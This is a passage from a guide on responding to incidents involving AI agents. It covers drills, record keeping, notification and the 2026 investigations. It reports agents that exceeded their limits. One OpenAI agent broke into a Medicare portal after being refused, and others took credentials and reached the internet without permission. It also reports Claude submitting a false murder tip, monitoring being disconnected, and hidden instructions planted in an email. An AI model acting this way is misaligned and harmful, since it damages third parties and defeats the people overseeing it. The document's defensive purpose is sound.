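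| 18:44 | The agent's log describes the changes as part of a data-quality instruction. Nobody remembers giving one | Does this delay or reverse the stop? | Staff who wait while they look for the instruction are treating the agent's explanation as fact |
| 18:50 | The database changes have stopped, but customers are still receiving confirmation emails | What can the agent still affect, and who can stop it? | If everyone turns to the database administrator, the plan covers one login and not the whole agent |
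| 18:55 | The engineer suggests restarting the server to be safe, which would erase the paused agent's memory | Restart, or copy the memory first? | An immediate restart suggests that staff haven't checked whether the agent can still do harm |
| 19:05 | The model supplier's support line promises a reply on Monday. The agent's owner is on a flight | Who phones whom? | The contact list has no emergency number, or the deputy doesn't know he is in charge |
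| 19:20 | The courier will collect at 20:00, and some parcels have changed addresses | Which parcels stay behind? | If dispatch holds everything or nothing, nobody can match the database log to orders |
| 20:10 | The engineer finds hidden instructions in a customer's email. They may not be the cause | What changes in the response? | If staff stop restoring records to hunt for an attacker, the plan depends too much on the cause |
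| Monday, 09:00 | Sixty requests are waiting. The sales director wants the agent back, and its settings look correct | Who may restart it, and after which tests? | If somebody offers to switch it on, the approval rule exists only on paper |

The facilitator times the first decision with a real clock and adds 30 lost records for every minute of discussion to the 270 lost while the alert arrives and the stop takes effect. The exercise includes the agent's explanation at 18:44 because people find a plausible reason hard to ignore. In TechRadar, Mitiga's executive advises checking an agent's account of itself against other records.

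The email at 20:10 is a harder test. An attacker may be involved, so staff should save the email, search for similar ones and tell the head of data protection. Somebody also has to keep restoring the customers' addresses, which are wrong whether or not there is an attacker.

CoSAI recommends blameless reviews after an incident, and the same approach works for exercises. A duty manager who hesitates may be following a plan that lists the operations director's phone number above the instruction to stop the agent. If she expects criticism for hesitating, she will learn to give the right answer during exercises, and the retailer won't find out what she would do on a Saturday night.

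### What a live drill adds, and how often to hold one

In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator announces that an order to stop has worked, so the exercise cannot show whether the order would work in practice. The retailer could have held ten of these exercises without discovering that its revoked token stayed valid for 58 minutes. In a live drill, the duty manager receives a real alert without warning, runs the real script against dummy customers and tries to reach the engineer. The drill measures how long this takes and whether the people involved have the right passwords and phones with them.

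A live drill is worse at testing judgement because staff can't hold back real parcels or send worrying messages to real customers just for practice, and few companies would repeat a weekend of decisions every few months. The retailer needs both kinds of exercise.

No law sets an interval for a company like this one, though financial firms in the EU must test their plans at least yearly. A reasonable schedule for the retailer would be:

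- a tabletop exercise every six months, with a new scenario each time
- a live drill every quarter, with at least one a year at night or on a weekend
- a call to every number on the contact list each month

The retailer should also repeat the relevant part of the exercise after any change to the model, harness, tools, suppliers or weekend rota. If an exercise exposes a failure, staff should fix it and retest that part within a couple of weeks.

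### The record of an exercise

The record should allow somebody who wasn't there to work out what the players knew, what they decided and when. The retailer's could look like this, with invented names and results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exercise | Tabletop, 17 November 2026, 14:00 to 15:15, using version 2 of the plan |
| Facilitator | Priya Nair, internal audit |
| Players | Weekend duty manager, engineer on call, Tom Reid as deputy owner, head of data protection, dispatch supervisor, one clerk, harness contractor |
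| Time to order a stop | 9 minutes, against a target of 2. Estimated damage: 540 records |
| First failure | The duty manager phoned Janet Oakes before acting, because the plan listed her number first |
| Repair | The instruction to stop is now the first line. In an unannounced drill on Saturday 28 November, the duty manager gave the order in 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Second failure | The model supplier's number reached its sales office |
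| Repair | The contract manager obtained an emergency number. The supplier answered a test call on Sunday 22 November |
| Third failure | Dispatch could not list orders by changed address |
| Repair | Open. The IT manager will supply a report by 18 December. Until then, dispatch holds every parcel after a serious incident |
| Reviewed by | Janet Oakes, 20 November, and again on 30 November after the retests |

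Staff should attach the facilitator's script and the original timestamped notes, because a summary written a week later tends to make decisions look more orderly than they were. They should also keep the version of the plan the players used, including its mistakes.

The third failure is the riskiest for the retailer. If parcels go to the wrong addresses in January and dispatch still has no report, the record will prove that managers knew about the problem and missed their own deadline. That is why dispatch has to follow the temporary instruction to hold every parcel.

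## Keeping evidence and notifying those affected

The facilitator of the hypothetical retailer's tabletop exercise knew what had gone wrong, but after a real incident nobody knows at first. Staff have to work it out from whatever their systems saved at the time. They also have to tell other people what happened, because some of them can't protect themselves until they know.

### What to keep

An agent's permissions, prompts, model version and messages to other agents may all become evidence, as Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) points out, so ordinary network logs are not enough. The October federal practices call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which somebody could reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning, according to the National Law Review. For the retailer, that would mean keeping the following:

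| Record | What to save | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model and harness versions, with settings, for every run | Whether this was the agent somebody had approved |
| Instructions | The full text of the standing instructions, and the email that started the run | Whether anyone told the agent to act, including an attacker |
| Tool calls | Every request and response, including refused requests | What the agent did and what it attempted |
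| Reasoning trace | The text in which the model works through the task, if the supplier provides it | Why it may have acted |
| Credentials | An identifier for each one used, never the password or token itself | Whether the agent used a login that nobody had given it |
| Receiving systems | Logs from the database, mail server and network gateway | What changed |
| Authority | The permission record and deployment approval in force that day | Who had allowed what |
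| Response | Alerts, and the times at which staff read them and acted | How long the organisation took |

Some software logs only the actions that succeed, so records of refused requests are easily lost. These requests are often the first sign of trouble and may be the only trace of a near-miss. Developers also need to preserve the model's weights, any copies saved partway through training, and the environment in which the agent ran.

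### The agent's own account

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

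A model can write a convincing first-person statement that has no basis, so staff should treat an agent's explanation of an incident as a claim to be checked, as Mitiga's executive recommends in TechRadar. A reasoning trace is somewhat more useful because the model produces it during the task, but it can still be factually wrong. For example, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

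Logs from the receiving system are the best check, because the agent doesn't write them. When Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide through a website, Anthropic's records could establish what the model had typed into the form, but not whether a detective had spent time investigating it. The police settled that by finding the submission in the website's tip records (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

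AI-written summaries of logs need the same caution. In its Logging Reference Architecture, published in August 2026 for US federal agencies, CISA treats AI outputs as derived data and wants agencies to preserve the link between those outputs and the original record, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. If the retailer uses a model to summarise 3,000 log entries, it also has to keep the original entries.

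### Logs beyond the agent's reach

SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks in a readiness checklist whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its records, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. The second answer is weak if the agent, or anyone using its login, had permission to edit those records.

The retailer's harness therefore sends each log entry straight to storage under a separate account, where software can add entries but not change or delete them until they expire. Each entry contains a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so each night the system sends the latest one to the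 retailer's outside auditors.

This leaves a gap of up to a day before the auditors hold a copy. The fingerprints also can't prove that an entry was accurate when the harness wrote it, or that the harness logged everything. Comparing the harness log with the database log can reveal missing entries.

To test the arrangement, an engineer signs in with the agent's credentials and tries to edit a log entry, delete one and switch off logging. All three attempts should fail and raise an alert. The engineer then alters a copy of the log to confirm that the fingerprint check detects the change.

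### A reconstruction test

A company can keep every record in the table and still be unable to reconstruct what happened from them. To test this, staff pick a past run and give an outsider only the retained records. The outsider has to say what the agent did, under whose authority and with what effect, without questioning staff or opening the live systems.

Staff should test a randomly chosen run and the oldest one they still have records for, because overwritten instructions and deleted data cause the most trouble in old runs. Before handing over the records, somebody writes down the correct answers and seals them.

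The test also needs to include a change that the agent did not make. An engineer uses the agent's login to change a dummy customer's record without going through the agent, so the database logs a change that the harness never requested. An outsider who trusts the name on the login will wrongly attribute this change to the agent, when they should conclude that somebody else used its credentials.

On 2 December 2026 an employee of the retailer's auditors might examine a run from 6 November, with these invented results:

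| Question | Outsider's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It read one email, looked up one customer, changed her address and sent a confirmation | Correct |
| What were its instructions? | Revision 11, but only the text of revision 12 exists | Failed. A spelling correction had overwritten the old text, so the owner now saves every revision |
| Under whose authority? | Permission record version 3, and Janet Oakes's approval of 4 November | Correct |
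| What was the effect? | The address changed, but the confirmation seems to have left before the change | Partly correct. The mail server's clock was four minutes slow |
| Who changed the dummy record? | Someone using the agent's login, but not the agent | Correct |

The outsider also notices that the database keeps old addresses for only 90 days, so from February nobody will be able to tell which addresses the agent's earliest changes replaced. The retailer decides to copy each old address into the protected log.

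Checking that log entries are arriving would not have found any of these problems. According to Help Net Security, CISA similarly warns that a connected log source can be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, as part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It broke into the portal between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*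 (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts the government tabled in parliament.

After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the information the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

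That finding comes from OpenAI's own review of its agent. The test file means the agent had changed the server as well as read from it, so confirming that it changed nothing else would require the server's logs.

According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing past agent activity after the Hugging Face intrusion. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The article puts the delay between the breach and the email at 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. Using the same country's dates for both gives 83 days.

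Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had also been trying to come up with a standard for when to notify, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. Kwon said Altman did not know about it, although others in the company did.

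The notice itself went to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public, and described a "security vulnerability". It gave a reasonable account of what the agent had done and offered a briefing. But a message like that, in a mailbox like that, looks like a routine report from a researcher. Information Age sets out what followed:

- Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily sweep of the mailbox on Friday 11 September.
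- They began checking the vulnerability on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day.
- The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have found the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

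### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, which would also examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion. The minister responsible asked for the ageing portal's data to be moved to a better-protected portal.

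On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which he said include requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The government will also create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, citing The Guardian, words the reporting measure more cautiously, as a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting. The duty is likely, but its terms are still open, and it did not yet apply to AI companies in early December.

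The review also proposed considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Companies that report on time would probably get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*. The article also says the agent broke no current law. Australia's federal police said only that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has considered whether the agent broke the law.

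The length of the reporting period is undecided. Before the review, TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggested that the rule might copy an existing Australian requirement to disclose intrusions within 72 hours. If the 72 hours began when OpenAI discovered the breach, Services Australia would have heard in mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach.

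### Comparing the delays

Anthropic discovered the false police tip 72 days after its model sent it. Australia's 84 days, which people often compare with this figure, ended when the developer told the victim, so the two figures measure different things.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer discovers it | By 12 August, after 54 days | 28 September, after 72 days |
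| Developer tells the organisation | 10 September, 29 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |
| Total before notification | 83 days | 81 days |
| Public disclosure | 24 September, after 97 days | 9 October, after 83 days |

(The Medicare dates are Australian.) Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to find its incident but reported it much more quickly. Anthropic's main problem was detection, and OpenAI would have gained most from a notification rule. Neither explanation for the delay would satisfy the recipients. Philadelphia's police called the combined delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, although they found no unauthorised access to their systems.

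In Manifold Security's set of 59 public incidents, the median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days, which suggests that such delays are ordinary. This figure is comparable with the last row of the table, but it does not show when victims learned of the incident. It is probably too low for recent incidents, because the set closed on 30 October, before the slowest disclosures were made.

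Manifold also judged that companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version in 12%, according to IT Brew. Manifold sells security products for AI, so it benefits if disclosure looks poor, and what counts as "fully" disclosed is a matter of judgement. The percentages measure only what companies published. Some may know the cause but have legal reasons for not publishing it, and others may no longer have the records.

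An Australian audit found that the government agency Services Australia took at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### How long to keep records

Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, which is risky given these delays. Under that policy, a log from 19 June would be deleted on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability. In a worse case, described by Mitiga's executive in TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and by then a 90-day log would have been gone.

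The baseline for US federal agencies is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The retailer can do the same, because at 200 requests a week and perhaps 100 kilobytes a request, a year of agent records takes up about one gigabyte. The burden is far heavier for a large developer. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. But OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in August only because it still had the records from June.

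Privacy is the better argument for deleting logs. The retailer's logs contain customers' names, addresses and emails, and the GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May workshop described the same conflict between preserving prompts and tool records and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST has not yet said how to resolve it.

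One compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The retailer encrypts the full text of emails, prompts and old addresses, requires two people to open it, and deletes it after six months. For another six months it keeps a bare record of the time, the tool, the customer number, the software versions and whether the request succeeded. In the eighth month, an investigator could still tell which customer records the agent changed, but could no longer check an email for hidden instructions.

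Once staff suspect an incident, they have to suspend automatic deletion of the relevant records, because losing them after that point can count against the company. The National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile their retention schedules, privacy duties and evidence-preservation rules before an incident occurs. The retailer's plan could name the head of data protection to order the suspension, and somebody should actually switch deletion off during an exercise.

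### Records held by suppliers

Suppliers may hold some of this evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to include evidence commitments, audit rights and notification clauses.

The harness saves a copy of every request and response, but the retailer still needs the supplier for any reasoning text the supplier withholds and for information about changes to filters or the model. The retailer's contract should state which records the supplier keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over. A small customer may not be able to negotiate these terms, but it can at least find out what the supplier offers by requesting the records of one ordinary run during a reconstruction test. If the supplier takes three weeks to respond, the retailer should plan to handle the first days of an incident without those records.

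### Legal privilege and sharing

In many countries, legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from an opponent. The federal practices do not mention privilege, and the National Law Review recommends having a lawyer direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate. But under the federal practices, operators should share timelines and transcripts with responders at affected organisations, and giving them a privileged report could end the protection.

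The retailer can avoid much of the conflict by writing a factual timeline, with supporting logs, that it expects to share, and keeping the lawyers' assessment of fault and liability in a separate document. Privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, or logs that existed before the lawyers became involved, so leaving them out of the timeline would gain little and delay the warning. Lawyers should review the wording of a notice, but the plan needs a time limit for that review, perhaps two hours for a first warning.

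### Whom to tell, and in what order

The people who can still limit the harm should hear first. Suppose the retailer's agent has overwritten 600 addresses and emailed 40 customers' details to another company. After containing the agent, the retailer could proceed like this:

| Order | Who | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that received the details | Within an hour, by phone and then in writing | Restrict access to the message and preserve its logs |
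| 2 | Affected customers, starting with those expecting parcels | The same day | Correct their address and watch for fraud |
| 3 | The data protection regulator, and any other authority with a claim to notice | By the legal deadline, even if the first two steps are unfinished | Give directions and warn others |
| 4 | The public | Once affected parties have had a chance to act, on a date fixed in advance | Check whether the incident affects them |

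Different staff should handle these steps in parallel, since a regulator's deadline applies whether or not the retailer has emailed its customers. The order may also change. If an agent breaks into a system whose owner the retailer can't identify or reach, the retailer should notify the national cyber agency first because the agency may be able to find the owner. If a live danger affects people the retailer can't contact, the retailer should issue a public warning immediately.

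OpenAI said it delayed because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*. That reason deserves some sympathy, because a premature notice can be wrong, and each of the more than 100 organisations OpenAI has now notified had to spend time checking. However, Services Australia had the server's logs and could have helped establish the facts in August. Kwon accepted at the inquiry that it is better to notify people even with partial information. He said the company now notifies affected parties immediately and sends regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

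Delaying publication is easier to justify. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was far too long, but that the right timing depends partly on how long a company needs to close the vulnerability. Publishing the method of the Medicare break-in before Services Australia had fixed the portal would have helped attackers. Under the federal practices, details should be made public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

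A first notice can be short. It should state when the agent acted, including the time zone, which accounts and network addresses it used, and what it read, changed or left behind. The notice should separate confirmed facts from open questions, ask the recipient to preserve its logs, and include a phone number that somebody answers at night. If the event was a breach, the subject line should say so.

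The retailer may also be harmed by an agent it does not use, as Services Australia and Philadelphia's police were. It can test its response cheaply by having somebody outside the security team email its public security address on a Friday evening. The email should be a realistic notice that another company's agent has entered the retailer's customer database. The test measures how long the message takes to reach the duty manager and whether she knows which logs to save.

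## What investigators asked for in 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion, officials wanted to see OpenAI's records rather than rely on what the company chose to tell them. Between 31 July and 9 September 2026, members of Congress and state attorneys general sent OpenAI at least seven letters and orders. Florida, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and California took further steps in the autumn. These requests and allegations show what officials thought worth asking about, but they don't settle what the law requires.

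### Letters from Congress

The first letter was the mildest. On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They were concerned that its models had overcome their controls and that the company had apparently not noticed in real time. The letter, on the website of the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), contains no numbered questions, document requests or deadline.

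Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members went much further on 10 August. In their letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), they asked OpenAI 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, and gave it two weeks to answer. They asked who had classified the models' risk level and when, what tools and credentials the models had received, and at what point OpenAI could have halted the incident. They also wanted OpenAI to publish the logs and, if training had resumed, to explain why it thought that was safe.

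Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks, and the researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June and tried to cut off access. In seven questions dated 9 September (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for a list of every such site and the reason OpenAI had not disclosed them. He also asked when the company's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and why OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra after acknowledging that the model was harder to monitor.

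Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation the same day with 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October. According to Mother Jones, he asked why OpenAI had continued testing after seeing "rogue AI activity", and requested an account of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he also requested documents on internal policies and procedures. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) adds that he sought internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions.

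None of these letters can compel an answer. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but Casar and Blumenthal belonged to the minority party and couldn't do so alone. Hawley was better placed to obtain one because he chaired a subcommittee.

### The states' letter and Alabama's subpoena

In a letter led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve 11 categories of material. The letter did not require OpenAI to hand anything over, but it warned of spoliation sanctions, the penalties courts can impose on a party that loses or destroys evidence.

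The attorneys general also demanded protection for whistleblowers. They asked OpenAI to stop every internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, but this request covered other similar tests.

Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into whether the company's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke state consumer protection law, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated 20 August, relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. It contains 16 requests and gave OpenAI until 10:00 on 14 September to respond.

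For anyone designing a record-keeping system, the subpoena's instructions are as useful as its requests. OpenAI had to provide:

- every earlier version of each document, including drafts
- for each document that no longer exists, the name of whoever was responsible for destroying it, with the date, method and reason
- electronic details such as the author, the last person to edit a file and the times of any changes
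- a list of anything withheld as legally privileged, with the basis for each claim
- relevant material that its agents or employees hold
- a sworn statement that the search was diligent and complete, with the names of people who could testify to it.

The hypothetical retailer would struggle with the second item. It would have to name the employee who overwrote revision 11 of its agent's instructions and explain why the old text was gone. An innocent explanation would probably satisfy an investigator, but the retailer still couldn't show what the overwritten instructions were.

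### What the requests cover

Casar's first letter, Blumenthal's letter, the states' letter and Alabama's subpoena contain 57 numbered items in total. The table lists each item under its main subject. Some items could reasonably go under a different subject, so small differences between the subject counts mean little. The count excludes Hawley's questions because press reports paraphrase only a few of them.

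| Main subject | Casar | Blumenthal | Fifteen states | Alabama | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: what agents could reach, including credentials they found | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Approvals: who was involved, what warnings they had, and why tests or releases went ahead | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Containment: isolation, monitoring, stopping, and other escapes | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Response: discovery, investigation and repair | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
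| Notification: whom OpenAI told | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The incident, tests or models in general | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| All items | 23 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 57 |

Two requests appear in all four documents. One is for information about other incidents in which agents exceeded their limits, which Hawley also requested. An organisation that records only its worst incident will have trouble answering, so it needs to keep a list that includes near-misses.

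Investigators also asked about earlier warnings and recommendations. Casar asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of the risk. Blumenthal asked which of the safety committee's recommendations the company had rejected. Alabama asked for the name of every employee who had raised a concern about model testing, and all related documents. The emails that two employees sent to OpenAI's executives before the intrusion would fall within that request. The retailer's equivalent is the IT manager's overruled objection, which is recorded with the reason in the deployment approval.

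The low count for notification is a little misleading. Three more of Casar's questions partly concern telling others, and all four documents predate the disclosure of the Medicare portal breach on 24 September. Later investigators would probably ask more about notification.

Investigators did not explicitly request the record of a drill or a containment test in any of the 57 items. The states came close when they accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was isolated. Casar's group asked whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began. Alabama's request for all documents on safety measures would cover any test results OpenAI has. A dated test result would be a much better answer than a policy document to investigators' questions about whether a safeguard existed and worked.

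### The FTC inquiry

The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have broken federal law on unfair and deceptive practices. It took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion in July, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, which relies on an anonymous source. The source expected the FTC to look at harm from rogue AI systems and to seek testimony from top executives.

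About two weeks after news of the inquiry broke on 30 September, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands. These orders can require documents, written answers and testimony, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce them. A spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Their contents are known only from an Axios report that they cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Witnesses under these demands testify to the FTC, so CBS's statement that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress looks like a mistake.

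Other organisations may have to produce records too. Axios reported that the FTC planned to subpoena third parties later, and the National Law Review mentions reports that the agency will seek testimony from METR's researchers. An evaluator should therefore expect investigators to ask for its copy of the evidence as well as the developer's.

### California's lawsuit

The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) dates the state's formal investigation of OpenAI to August and the subpoena to the end of September. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI,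 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count violations differently. The orders and the claim on profits could matter much more to OpenAI. A lawsuit also lets each side demand evidence from the other, including testimony under oath.

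OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Casar had asked for similar counts in August but did not get them. OpenAI may have disclosed the figure to Bonta because of the subpoena, or because its review of past activity had progressed by then.

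### Florida, Montana and the position in December

Florida's case mainly concerns ChatGPT and is only partly about agents. The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, six weeks before the intrusion. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI's conduct before any trial. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the motion among the inquiries into the Hugging Face incident. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* gives the status as under deliberation.

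Much less is known about Montana. Nguyen and colleagues link to an announcement that its attorney general, Austin Knudsen, had opened an investigation after the breach. Montana can demand records under its consumer protection law, but it is unclear whether it has. The investigation is separate from Knudsen's 14 October lawsuit over ChatGPT's effects on minors, which is covered in Cat Country 102.9's *Montana The Latest State to Sue ChatGPT for Endangering Kids*. Another multistate investigation deals with user data, minors and advertising, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, so a headline about states investigating OpenAI may not concern agents.

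| Inquiry | Power | Latest known step | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Orders for documents, answers and testimony | Demands sent in October | A spokesperson's confirmation and press reports |
| California | Subpoena, then a civil lawsuit | Suit filed on 16 November | The complaint, and the announcement of the subpoena |
| Fifteen states | A request to preserve evidence, backed by possible court sanctions | Letter of 3 August | The full letter |
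| Alabama | Subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Response due on 14 September | The full subpoena |
| Montana | State consumer protection law | Investigation announced | The announcement |
| Florida | Motion in an existing lawsuit | Under deliberation | The June complaint and the motion |
| Senator Hawley | Senate subcommittee investigation | Answers due on 1 October | The letter |
| Other members of Congress | None beyond a request | Casar's second deadline was 15 September, Blumenthal's 24 September | The letters, and OpenAI's reply to Casar |

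### How OpenAI answered

In August OpenAI promised to share a technical report with government authorities and publish its findings, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). It published the report on 26 August. On 31 August, a week after the deadline, it replied to Casar's group, referring them to its conference talk and blog post, the METR and Redwood investigation, and reports from Hugging Face and JFrog.

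Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient on 2 September and listed nine points that the company had not answered. They included how often models had reached the internet without permission, what happened to the credentials and data they took, and whether OpenAI had told law enforcement. He also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its reply, but had not described or counted them.

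It is well established that OpenAI's reply was late and incomplete, but uncertain whether the company produced any logs. Mother Jones reports that it handed over some on 31 August, but Casar wrote two days later that it had failed to release the logs. He is the better source on what his office received. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI showed him some logs privately, because he had asked for them to be published.

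Published reports largely answer Casar's questions about the timeline, so pointing to them was reasonable. That doesn't work for a question such as who approved a risk classification, if no published report names the person. Alabama's subpoena would not have allowed this kind of reply, because it required OpenAI to state which request each document answered.

Casar slightly overstated one point when he wrote that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after both the June and July alerts. In July, staff took the compromised server offline, and the tests resumed two days later.

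The senators also objected to the limits on outside scrutiny. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details, and Blumenthal asked whether it had refused METR and Redwood any information. Kapko quotes OpenAI's response to Hawley's investigation, in which the company said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", namely misaligned model activity.

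### Management's decisions or the model's behaviour

Nguyen, Meyer, Pickersgill and Kshirsagar object to explaining the incident by calling a model "rogue" or "misaligned" (pursuing something other than what its developer intended). In their essay and a companion report from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, they instead use the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards. They think an investigation should begin with the decisions of people at OpenAI, because those people set the agents' goals and limits.

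They worry, partly for tactical reasons, that an investigator who starts by asking why the model did something strange may end up treating the incident as new and unforeseeable, which would help the company's defence. They point instead to the 64 days between the first sighting in May and the discovery of the last running copy in July. They also write that there is no evidence that anyone would have been unable to control the agents.

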